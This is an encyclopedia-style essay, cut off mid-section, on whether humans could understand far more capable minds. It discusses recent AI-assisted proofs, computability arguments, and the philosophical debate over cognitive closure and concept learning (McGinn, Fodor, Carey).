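# Can human minds understand far more capable minds? Cognitive limits and the argument from computation

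## What it would mean to understand a far more capable mind

Philosophers of mind ask whether humans could understand a mind much more capable than their own, and progress in artificial intelligence has given the question practical importance. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that human thought has fixed limits that would prevent us from understanding a mind far beyond ours. Others argue that we could understand it, based on the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any such procedure, and on this view that includes whatever happens in the more capable mind. Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means and on what makes one mind "far" more capable than another.

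On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The conjecture dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get bigger. If it is true, the count of primes strays as little as possible from a known estimate, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than a conventional proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he wrote that he had chosen the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the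 parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

The proof nevertheless passed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that the outside checks also covered whether the code states the right hypothesis, and that nobody had yet produced a human-readable explanation of the argument.

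### Four senses of understanding

Someone who asks whether Alpöge understood Claude could be asking about prediction, about the proof, about Claude's concepts or about Claude as a whole.

People can be good at predicting some aspects of a more capable mind's work and bad at predicting others. Mathematicians could have predicted what a successful proof would conclude, because almost all of them already believed the hypothesis, but the timing surprised them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge did not foresee the route the proof would take, even though he was steering the work. Similarly, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a grandmaster, but few people can predict its next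 move.

Following a particular result is a different accomplishment. It means going through what the mind produced and seeing why it holds. Alpöge has every line of the proof but cannot yet do this for Claude's share of it. Checking the steps one at a time would not be enough, because a reader also wants to know which steps contain the main idea. OpenAI released an earlier AI proof in September 2026, a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR, for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that the paper does not make clear what is important and what is routine.

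It was not even clear which argument a reader of that paper had to follow. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared it with the Lean code that OpenAI published alongside it and found different arguments in the two. For example, to control the first *m* derivatives of a certain function, OpenAI's Lean code uses *m* + 5 derivatives of another function, while the paper it accompanies uses *m* + 4. The code also reaches its weaker bound by a different argument. A reader who understood that passage of the paper would therefore have followed reasoning that the computer never checked.

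Two minds share concepts when each can form the ideas the other thinks with. By this measure, the Riemann proof looks fairly ordinary. Lean requires an explicit definition of every concept a proof uses, so a person can look up any that Claude introduced. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also reports a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Alpöge seems to have more trouble following the argument than understanding its concepts.

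Claude's internal processes may be less ordinary than its writing. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether large language models such as Claude use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, which they call xeno-representations. A researcher might locate one inside a model, measure when it is active, alter it and watch the model's behaviour change, and still be unable to say what it represents. Lacking the concept would be a greater obstacle than lacking a word. Russian speakers must choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has only "blue", but English speakers can grasp the difference as soon as someone points it out.

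So far, the argument for xeno-representations is only that they are possible. Pierucci and colleagues argue that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties must go undescribed. Whether any trained model uses an undescribed property is, as they say, an empirical question. Other philosophers distrust any talk of alienness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rejects talk of "alien intelligence" as "an almost complete dodge", arguing that the label rests on a system's behaviour and ignores how the system learns and what it represents. This criticism has force against the label but less against Pierucci and colleagues, who propose to study what models represent.

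Lastly, a person might have a working model of the other mind complete enough to predict what it would do in any circumstances and explain why. Nobody claims to have such a model of Claude, and possessing the machine doesn't provide one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof by a system that the company had built and was still training, and also said that the company was "focusing on understanding this model".

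These achievements are surprisingly independent of one another. Mathematicians predicted the conclusion of the Riemann proof without following a line of it. Alpöge shares the vocabulary of number theory with Claude but is still lost in places. If xeno-representations exist, an engineer could predict a model's behaviour from measurements without having the concepts behind it. Following a cleaned-up version of the proof from start to finish would not enable a student to predict what Claude would do with the next problem. An argument that humans could never "understand" a superior mind may therefore be sound for one of these achievements and fail for the others.

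### Superintelligence, speed and strangeness

A mind far beyond ours is usually called a superintelligence. The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a slightly weaker definition, which requires greatly superior performance in virtually all domains of interest.

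A far more capable mind could be better than ours only because it is faster. It would then take the same steps as a human thinker, with the same concepts and in the same order, but take more of them in an hour. A person with enough time could follow everything it did, though the time required might be absurd. OpenAI's system ran about 10,000 copies of its model at once and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. A person who read 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,600 years to read them, even if every sentence were perfectly plain.

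A mind could also think in ways that ours does not. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that no human viewer notices. Later experiments suggested that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image data that human eyes do not pick up, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs grasp nothing. Slowing such a program down would not make those features visible to us, but experimenters were able to establish that they were there.

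Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this kind of case to argue against the assumption that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. For any formula that yields a single score, another formula that is about equally plausible will yield a very different one. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, and they think a general superintelligence is much less likely than such a lopsided system.

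The objection undermines loose talk of a mind "a thousand times smarter" than a person, but not Good's definition, which needs no weights. Suppose that mind A scores higher than mind B on every task, and write *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for their scores on task *i*. For any task weights *w*ᵢ that are non-negative and not all zero, A's weighted total Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ exceeds B's total Σ*w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. But if B scores higher on even one task in ten thousand, some weighting puts B first. Superiority in every activity is therefore well defined, but it is a demanding condition that real systems may never meet.

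"Far beyond" also has a clear meaning within a single domain, such as number theory, and most questions about understanding can be asked one domain at a time. The objection does show that being hard to understand is different from being superior. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people struggle to understand even the goals of an octopus, and nobody thinks this is because octopuses are superior to people.

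### Uncrossable and practical gaps

A gap between two minds is uncrossable if no amount of time, memory, tools or teaching would let the weaker mind overcome it. A practical gap is one that enough time, memory or tools would overcome, though the weaker mind may never have them. A practical gap can be so large that a person would need longer than the age of the universe to close it.

The Riemann proof, as Alpöge released it, shows what a practical gap looks like. At ten seconds a line, which is generous for code of this kind, a reader working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read its 17 million lines. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that by 29 November one team of mathematicians had compressed the code to some 76,000 lines, which would take between five and six weeks to read at the same pace. In nine days, people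 with computers had removed what was superfluous, without any change in human mental ability. The example cannot show that every gap will shrink like this, and shorter code is not yet an explanation, but it does show that a first encounter with the work of a stronger mind is a poor guide to which kind of gap a reader faces.

It also matters whether the one trying to understand is an unaided brain or a scaffolded mind, meaning a person together with writing, mathematics, computers and other people. A scaffolded mind can do a great deal that a brain cannot do alone.

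### What a computation is

The argument that all such gaps are practical rests on a few results about computation. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that does what a clerk does when calculating by rote. This device, now called a Turing machine, has an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol being read, which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one square left or right, and which state the machine enters next.

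A machine with a very small table can add one to a binary number. The head starts at the right-hand end of the number. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine leaves 1100 (twelve). Machines with longer tables can multiply, sort a list or play chess.

Since a rule table is finite, someone can write it out as a string of symbols and put the string on a tape. Turing showed that there is a universal machine, which can carry out any computation another machine can, given its program and enough time and memory. If ⟨M⟩ stands for the written-out table of machine M, and *x* for some input, then the universal machine U satisfies

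U(⟨M⟩, *x*) = M(*x*).

The universal machine U simulates a machine M by looking up M's rules one at a time and applying them. If M would run forever, so does U. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited. A person with the rule table, a pencil and an unlimited supply of paper can do the same, but very slowly.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion; Turing placed it "between a theorem and a definition". In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) also defends a physical version, that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system,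 and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although the simulation may take exponentially longer. A machine of any intelligence is a physical object, so on this reasoning it could at most compute the same things more efficiently. The conclusion is only as secure as the physics, and the exponential slowdown means that there could still be enormous practical gaps.

Some yes-or-no problems with infinitely many inputs are undecidable, meaning that no single Turing machine gives the right answer for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose that some program H always answered correctly. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program *p*, uses H to check whether *p* stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers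 yes and stopping if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

Some questions about programs, such as whether a program halts, are undecidable, which means only that no single method answers them for every program. People can still answer them for a great many particular programs. If the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis is right, a superintelligence has no general method for the halting problem either.

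### The two arguments

One argument holds that humans may never be able to understand a superintelligence. Our way of forming concepts evolved for other purposes, and every other animal has cognitive limits that it cannot notice, so it would be remarkable if we had none. There may then be truths to which we are cognitively closed, meaning that we could never form the concepts needed to grasp them. A greater mind might think in those concepts, and more time and paper would not help a person who lacks them.

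The opposing argument starts from the universal Turing machine. If the greater mind is a physical system, and physical systems compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot, then some program describes everything it does. A person with pencil and paper can execute that program, one rule at a time. The two minds then differ in speed and memory, which is a practical gap. The gap would be absolute only if the greater mind could compute something no Turing machine can, for instance by completing infinitely many steps or using infinitely precise quantities.

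## The argument that human minds are closed to some truths

Philosophers who think that some truths lie beyond human minds usually begin with biology. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The human mind is an evolved organ.
2. Every organ has a fixed scope, so there are things that it cannot do.
3. Therefore, some truths lie outside the scope of the human mind.

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the premises, but the premises alone do not establish the conclusion. Human legs also have a fixed scope, since they can only take steps of a certain length and speed, yet a walker with enough time can reach any place that a path leads to. An organ's limits may restrict how it works without putting any particular result out of reach. Defenders of the argument therefore have to identify something about the mind that would keep it from certain truths however much time it had.

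### Where the limits might come from

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, compares this division with Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky thinks children can learn a language from patchy evidence because they are born with expectations about grammar, which also make other possible languages unlearnable. He supposes that people also have a "science-forming faculty", the mental capacities they use in scientific inquiry, which leads them to some theories and away from others. Alien scientists with a different faculty might arrive at theories that no human could. Chomsky considers it a truism that such limits exist, and complains about critics who deride this view as "mysterianism".

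Chomsky's comparison with language supports his conclusion less than it seems to. A child could not pick up an alien grammar the way children pick up a human one, but a linguist might still work out its rules one at a time. Likewise, people might slowly reach a theory by other means even if their science-forming faculty never led them to it. Chomsky also has no test for telling a mystery from a problem that no one has solved yet, and he doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

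The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) without relying on evolution. Anything that has beliefs and learns must have some built-in structure, which is why people can learn and bricks cannot. Fodor found it hard to see how a theory could give a mind such a structure without implying that there are beliefs it cannot entertain. He called a mind with limits of this kind "epistemically bounded". His reasoning applies to every finite mind, so a superintelligence would be bounded too, though perhaps in different places. (Fodor also held that people can only recombine basic concepts they are born with, which would make the limits especially rigid.)

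Fodor's "hard to see how" is not a proof, and universal machines are a difficult case for his argument. A universal machine's fixed rule table determines how it computes and how fast, but doesn't rule out any computation that another machine could carry out, so Fodor would have to explain why minds are different.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a reason to expect that evolution left limits on what we can understand. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) summarise it in *The end of science?*, natural selection tends to produce quick solutions to problems in an animal's immediate surroundings, and brainpower uses a lot of the body's resources. Ancestors who could have understood the whole universe would have used more of those resources without leaving more descendants. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution, arguing that large brains would never have been worth the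 resources they use if the world had not been intelligible to them. We can't infer much from either argument about subjects far removed from our ancestors' lives. People can do number theory even though our ancestors had no use for it, presumably because abilities that evolved for other purposes could be combined.

### McGinn's account of closure

Colin McGinn, the philosopher who introduced the term "cognitive closure", worked out the idea in most detail. According to McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), a type of mind is closed to a property if the ways it forms concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has sensed or felt, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume believed ours are. Such a mind could watch water boil and wonder why it boils, but could never form the idea of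 an atom. McGinn does not think human minds work this way, but he thinks they must work in some particular way, and that it would be surprising if that way suited every question we can ask.

McGinn's main example is the question of how a brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains it. We might look for P by introspection, but we would find only our experiences, not how they depend on the brain. We might also examine brains, but we would perceive only physical things laid out in space. Scientists often go beyond what they perceive by introducing theoretical concepts, so McGinn needs a reason why they could not do so here. According to *Mysteries and Scandals* (Pérez, 2005), McGinn holds that we can create new concepts of this kind only by analogy with the large-scale, spatial things we observe, and that no such analogy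 would lead to P.

This would be a mechanism for closure if it were true, but the history of science counts against it. Pérez points to energy, spin and valence (an atom's capacity to form chemical bonds) as theoretical concepts that scientists did not form by spatial analogy. If physicists and chemists were able to form these concepts, McGinn has to show why nobody could form a concept of P.

In a book of 1993 McGinn put forward a broader conjecture about human understanding. He suggested that we understand something by identifying its basic elements and the laws under which they combine. Physicists explain objects in terms of particles, linguists explain sentences in terms of words and rules of grammar, and geometers build figures out of lines and planes. Conscious states do not seem to be made of neurons in this way. Pinker is sympathetic to a similar idea, that the mind gets its power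 from combining parts and so is badly matched to problems like consciousness and free will, which do not seem to have parts. Vlerick sets out McGinn's reasoning in three steps:

- Humans can grasp only representations that combine elements under laws.
- Some aspects of the world cannot take that form.
- So humans cannot grasp some aspects of the world.

Vlerick denies the first step, partly because sciences that rely on statistics, such as economics and epidemiology, do not seem to fit the pattern. Even Pavlov (2024), who defends McGinn on other points in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, thinks the comparison between minds and software threatens the conjecture. A computer program is not simply the sum of the electrical events in the chip that runs it, yet nobody concludes that programs are beyond human understanding, and people write vast numbers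 of them.

Consciousness appeared early in evolution, so McGinn suspects that the theory explaining it is fairly simple, perhaps simpler than theories we already have. In his view, we miss it because of the type of problem it is, and a large increase in general intelligence would not help. Fodor wrote in "Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind", his review of McGinn in the *London Review of Books*, that either we are not smart enough or we are smart in the wrong way, and that these may amount to the same thing. But the difference matters for whether the gap between two minds is practical or uncrossable. More time, paper and help might make up for not being smart enough, whereas someone who is smart in the wrong way could have all three and still be stuck.

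Thomas Nagel defended the general possibility of closure in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) without proposing a mechanism. Some people never pass the mental age of nine and cannot come to understand general relativity. Nagel asks us to imagine a species made up entirely of such people. Space-time would still be curved, although nobody could ever know it. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could understand, he would be right, and we cannot rule out that we are in the same position. The example shows persuasively that truth does not depend on anybody's ability to grasp it. But it assumes that these people have a permanent limit, so it offers no evidence that ordinary adults have one too.

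### The analogy with animals

The most familiar evidence for closure comes from other species. McGinn observes that monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and humans things that monkeys cannot. Monkeys, for example, have no concept of an electron and could not acquire one. Human minds are also biological products, so it would be odd if no truths were closed to them.

This is an argument from analogy. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) compares its strength with that of an argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid inferred that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some respects, such as being lit by the sun and having moons. Such resemblances can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously but cannot establish it. Demircioglu claims only that the analogy with animals makes human cognitive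 closure worth taking seriously.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Daniel Dennett (1991) argued that McGinn had not made his case. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it cannot understand the questions either, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. McGinn would therefore need an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn does say that people born blind cannot conceive of the experience of seeing red, and that humans cannot conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation, but Dennett replied that McGinn had merely assumed this.

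Dennett also used Chomsky's and Fodor's own views on language to argue against them. Both had said that the human brain can parse, and so presumably understand, an endless number of grammatical sentences. Dennett argued that some of those sentences must express the best available solution to the problem of consciousness, and he saw no reason why we could not understand them. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further and claimed that anyone who understands a question also understands its possible answers.

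Kriegel's claim seems too strong. A medieval astronomer could ask what keeps the sun hot, and understand the question well enough to recognise that burning wood was a poor answer, centuries before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion. People did eventually form the concepts they needed, so the example does not show that anyone is permanently closed to an answer. But it does show that they had to do further work after understanding the question, and nothing guarantees that such work will always succeed. Dennett's argument from sentences has a similar weakness, because parsing a sentence is easier than grasping what it says. Someone reading a textbook on an unfamiliar subject can often parse a sentence without understanding it.

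Demircioglu replies that Dennett and Kriegel have misidentified what limits animals. He distinguishes linguistic closure, in which a creature cannot grasp a property because it cannot understand questions about it, from non-linguistic closure, which has nothing to do with questions. Dennett himself accepted that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Presumably neither animal can put a question into words, so the lack of questions cannot explain why the dog does worse. Some other feature of the dog's mind must be responsible, and humans might have limits of that sort even though we can ask questions about anything.

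Asking a question about something also requires very little knowledge of it. According to Demircioglu, a person who asks what theoretical physicists mean by "space–time" has asked a question about space–time, even if they know nothing else about it. Being able to ask is therefore weak evidence that one could understand the answer. Given his reply, the analogy is still a reason to think that closure is possible, but the reply doesn't show how likely closure is or which truths it would affect.

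### Having a theory and grasping it

So far "understanding" has covered two different things. We have representational access to something if we can form an accurate theory or description of it, and imaginative access if we can also grasp that theory intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of conflating the two. He claims that humans cannot reach the true theory of consciousness, but they argue that much of his evidence concerns how bewildered we feel when we think about consciousness, such as his remarks that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of and that "the head spins".

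The two kinds of access can be far apart. Probably nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but anyone can work out its properties. Each corner of an ordinary cube has three coordinates, each 0 or 1, so the cube has 2³ = 8 corners. A tesseract has four coordinates and therefore 2⁴ = 16 corners. An edge connects two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate, so four edges meet at each corner. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Each square face is formed by varying two of the four coordinates, which can be chosen in six ways, and fixing each of the other two at 0 or 1, which can be done in four ways. There are therefore 6 × 4 = 24 faces. Following this reasoning teaches someone a good deal about tesseracts but probably doesn't make them any better at visualising one.

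Quantum mechanics is a more important case because it describes the actual world. Physicists assign an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex, to each way that something can happen, and square its size to find the probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of size 0.1. If only one route is open, the probability of detection is 0.1² = 0.01. If both are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. Two positive amplitudes give (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04, which is twice the sum of the separate probabilities. One positive and one negative amplitude give (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0, so the particle never reaches the detector when both routes are open, although it could when only one was. Physicists can calculate such effects very accurately, but the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands quantum mechanics.

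Boudry and colleagues use this example to pose a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky. If humans count as closed to the quantum world, then a mind can be closed to something and still have an excellent scientific theory of it, and closure to consciousness would be much less serious than it sounds. If humans do not count as closed to the quantum world, then being bewildered by something is poor evidence of being closed to it.

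The charge that McGinn slides between two senses is fair for part of his case, because in his 1989 paper he treats our "deep bafflement" as a reason to suspect a permanent limit. But the charge does not apply to his argument about introspection and perception. If that argument were sound, we could not form the concept of P at all, and so could not write down a theory that mentioned it. The proper response is Pérez's objection that people have formed concepts in ways McGinn thinks impossible.

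Pavlov replies to Vlerick and Boudry in McGinn's defence. He points out that tesseracts are easy to accept, because a mathematician only has to add a dimension to ordinary geometry, and that calculations and experiments confirm the curvature of space-time. But philosophers have produced many theories of consciousness that contradict one another. We have representational access to all of them, meaning that we can state them, but we do not know which is true. As Pavlov reads McGinn, an intuitive grasp is what would let us recognise the true one. Without it, we could have the right theory and no reason to believe it.

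Pavlov's reply is a good objection to the idea that stating a theory is enough, but intuitive grasp would be an unreliable way to choose between theories. Vlerick and Boudry note that people had an excellent intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly put the Earth at the centre of everything. Physicists accept quantum mechanics, which hardly anyone finds intuitive, because its predictions come true. Pavlov's reply is therefore most convincing where rival theories don't differ in any prediction that anyone can test. Some theories of consciousness may be like that. If so, the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, and a cleverer mind would not obviously have more of it.

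### Aids to thinking, and limits without a wall

Another objection is that the argument considers the brain alone, whereas people think with tools. According to Dennett, a bare human brain probably cannot grasp long division, let alone calculus or photosynthesis, but people manage all three with pencil and paper. McGinn once compared the intellectual tasks for which humans are unfit to flying, which he said we should not even attempt. Vlerick responds that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Similarly, we cannot see ultraviolet light or hold a model of the world's climate in our heads, but we have instruments that detect the light and computers that run the model.

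McGinn could answer that these aids only supply more power, but that we lack the right kind of thought. Vlerick replies that they also change how people think. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant maintained that human minds could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. If that limit held no matter how much help people had, relativity would have been unthinkable, but Einstein was able to conceive of it by drawing on mathematics and the work of earlier scientists.

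Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting on our prospects. Because human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, the anthropologists might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time or wave functions. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then. The example is a reason not to predict cognitive limits from biology alone. It cannot show that we have no limits, because any truths that are closed to us would not be among the things we have since discovered.

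Other people are also an aid. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists as a group do. Pavlov asks who would know the truth about consciousness if researchers reached it only collectively, since each of them would remain as closed to it as before. The strength of this challenge depends on the kind of access in question. A group can have a theory, test it and use it even though no member knows all of it, so representational access can belong to a group. Imaginative access seems to require a single person who sees how everything fits together, and adding people to the group does not provide one.

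People can also improve their imaginative access, though the limits are hard to locate. Newton made orbits easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired from a high mountain so fast that it falls all the way round the Earth. Once orbits were familiar, Ernest Rutherford could use the solar system as a picture of the atom. His picture was inaccurate, but it helped physicists reach a better theory. Boudry and colleagues argue that there is no obvious end to how far people can go by using what they have learned to imagine to help them imagine something else. Experts in quantum mechanics develop a feel for it, and can often tell that an answer is wrong before doing the calculation.

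For these reasons they think that any limit to human understanding is probably soft rather than hard. A hard limit stops progress altogether, while a soft limit makes progress steadily more difficult without ever forcing it to stop. Suppose that one advance in some field takes two years of work, the next takes four, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. A thousand years of work would produce eight advances, and a million years would produce only eighteen. Every advance is possible, but most will never be made. A soft limit therefore produces a practical gap in the sense used earlier, though it might be just as discouraging as an uncrossable gap.

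Boudry and colleagues therefore demand that anyone who claims there is a hard limit show, for each alleged mystery, that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to a solution. Twenty aids can be combined in more than a million ways, and the demand also covers aids that nobody has invented yet. If the alleged mystery were the mind of a superintelligence, the aids would include the superintelligence's own explanations.

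This demand is severe but not absurd, because a proof of impossibility does not have to go through the cases one at a time. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable, for example, rules out every possible program at once. Nobody has produced a comparable proof about human concepts. *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019) reports that McGinn himself acknowledges that his thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument. The demand is fair to anyone who declares, as McGinn does, that humans will never explain consciousness. People who say only that there may be truths we cannot reach do not have to meet it, and Boudry and colleagues agree that this possibility remains open.

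### What the argument would imply for another mind's thoughts

Consciousness and free will, the usual examples of closure, are features of the world that humans find hard to explain. A superintelligence's thoughts would be different, because a thought is itself a way of representing something. Vlerick argues that we can lack another creature's way of representing things and still have access to the things themselves. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space by different methods. One uses coordinates, and the other divides its field of view into smaller and smaller frames until it has narrowed down the point.

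The first creature represents a point five-eighths of the way along a line as 0.625. The second, if it divides each frame in half, represents it as right, left, right and then the boundary where it stops. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both have found the same point, and each can locate points as precisely as it likes. Similarly, a superintelligence might think about prime numbers in a way that no human could share, and humans could still know the same facts by a different and perhaps much longer route. Vlerick's example shows that even if we cannot think some thoughts, it does not follow that there are facts we cannot know, though it does not prove that there will always be another route.

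This is less reassuring to someone who wants to know how the superintelligence itself thinks, since they need to understand its way of representing prime numbers. If we could never form its concepts, we may be unable to follow some of its arguments in the form it gives them. But its thoughts are also events in a physical system, and we can study them from outside, as zoologists study echolocation without knowing what it is like for the bat. We might then have representational access to its thoughts without imaginative access.

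McGinn's examples give little support to the idea that another mind's reasoning would be closed to us. In his 1989 paper, he says that people are adept at explaining one another's actions in terms of beliefs and desires and have some ability to theorize about language, although he considers both more advanced products of evolution than consciousness. He later added meaning to his list of mysteries, so perhaps we can never explain how any thought comes to be about anything. But that limit would apply equally to other people's thoughts, and we can still follow their arguments.

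The argument also gives no reason to expect closure to increase with intelligence. McGinn distinguishes truths that no possible mind could grasp from truths that are closed only to some types of mind, and the second kind of closure depends on how a mind forms its concepts. A much less intelligent creature that formed concepts differently might grasp something we cannot. A superintelligence that formed its concepts from perception and introspection, as McGinn thinks we do, would be as unable as we are to explain consciousness.

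## Whether a mind can learn concepts it cannot already express

McGinn's case for closure depends on a disputed account of how people form new concepts. Fodor's argument about learning is more exact and would apply to almost any such account. If it is sound, no teacher can give a mind a concept it could not already have built from the concepts it was born with. A superintelligence that started with richer concepts might then have thoughts it could never teach us.

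### Fodor's argument

In October 1975 the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli Palmarini organised a debate between Chomsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget at Royaumont, near Paris. Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages, each with a more powerful set of concepts than the last. Fodor, who also took part, argued that nobody could get from one such stage to the next by learning:

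1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can only form hypotheses that it can state in concepts it already has.
3. If the learner can state the correct hypothesis, it could already express the concept. If it cannot, it will never test that hypothesis and so never learn the concept.
4. Therefore, learning never adds to what a mind can express.

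*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates the first two steps with a typical experiment, in which people look at objects and work out which ones are "daxes". In the paper's example, a dax is anything small or red. Suppose every object is either small or large and either red or blue. There are then four kinds of object, and 2⁴ = 16 ways to decide which kinds are daxes. Someone who learns that small blue objects and large red ones are daxes, and that large blue ones are not, has two possibilities left. Either daxes are the things that are small or red, including those that are both, or they are the things that are small or red but not both. Learning whether a small red object is a dax settles which is correct.

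Fodor would deny that this person had acquired a concept. They could have stated all 16 possibilities in advance using "small", "red", "and", "or" and "not", and found out only which one was correct. According to *Nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014), he thought people who speak of concept learning confuse acquiring a concept with fixing a belief.

At Royaumont, Fodor gave an example of what a real gain would be. He imagined a mind that can join whole sentences with words like "and" and "not" but has no concept of "all". It can think that Rex barks and Fido barks, and so on for every dog it knows of. But "all dogs bark" also covers dogs it has never heard of, so no list of particular dogs has the same meaning. To learn "all", the mind would have to consider the hypothesis that "all dogs bark" is true if every dog barks, but "every" expresses the concept it lacks.

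The argument concludes that learning adds nothing to what a mind can express, but it leaves open how much a mind can express to begin with, so it doesn't by itself put anything beyond human understanding. In 1981 Fodor argued that hardly any everyday concepts can be defined in terms of simpler ones. This would make the inborn stock of concepts very large. People would be born with even the concept of a carburettor, and experience would merely trigger it. He added, "I am not convinced myself." Anyone who wants to derive a limit on human understanding has to show that our inborn stock is too poor to express certain things.

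Many critics have attacked the first step instead. In 2008 Fodor extended his claim to compound concepts such as "green or triangular". Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, replied that people also learn in ways that involve no hypothesis testing, such as memorising things or being told them. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) suggested that a neural network might organise itself into a more powerful structure without combining concepts. Rule and Piantadosi explain that a follower of Fodor would answer that a network's design fixes in advance every setting of its connections that training could produce, so training only selects among them. This answer seems right, but it also shows how little the argument rules out, because a network's designers may have no idea what it will learn even though every possible outcome was available from the start.

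### Learning the words before the meanings

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey gave the best-known reply to Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She argues that people can learn symbols as placeholders, with little or no meaning, and fill in the meaning later, a process she calls bootstrapping. Her main example, which she had already worked through in Carey (2004), is how children acquire the positive integers.

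Before they can talk, infants have at least two ways of representing quantities, both shared with other vertebrates. One keeps track of individual objects, but only up to three or four. The other gives a rough sense of larger quantities, good enough to tell eight dots from sixteen but not eight from nine, so neither can represent exactly seven.

Psychologists study what happens next by asking children to hand over a certain number of objects. In industrialised countries the sequence is roughly as follows:

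- At about two, children start to recite "one, two, three" much as they would a nursery rhyme. If an adult asks for a number of toys, they grab an arbitrary amount.
- At around two and a half, they reliably give one toy when asked for one. For any other number they give a handful.
- Over the next year they learn "two" and then "three", with months between each step, and some also learn "four".
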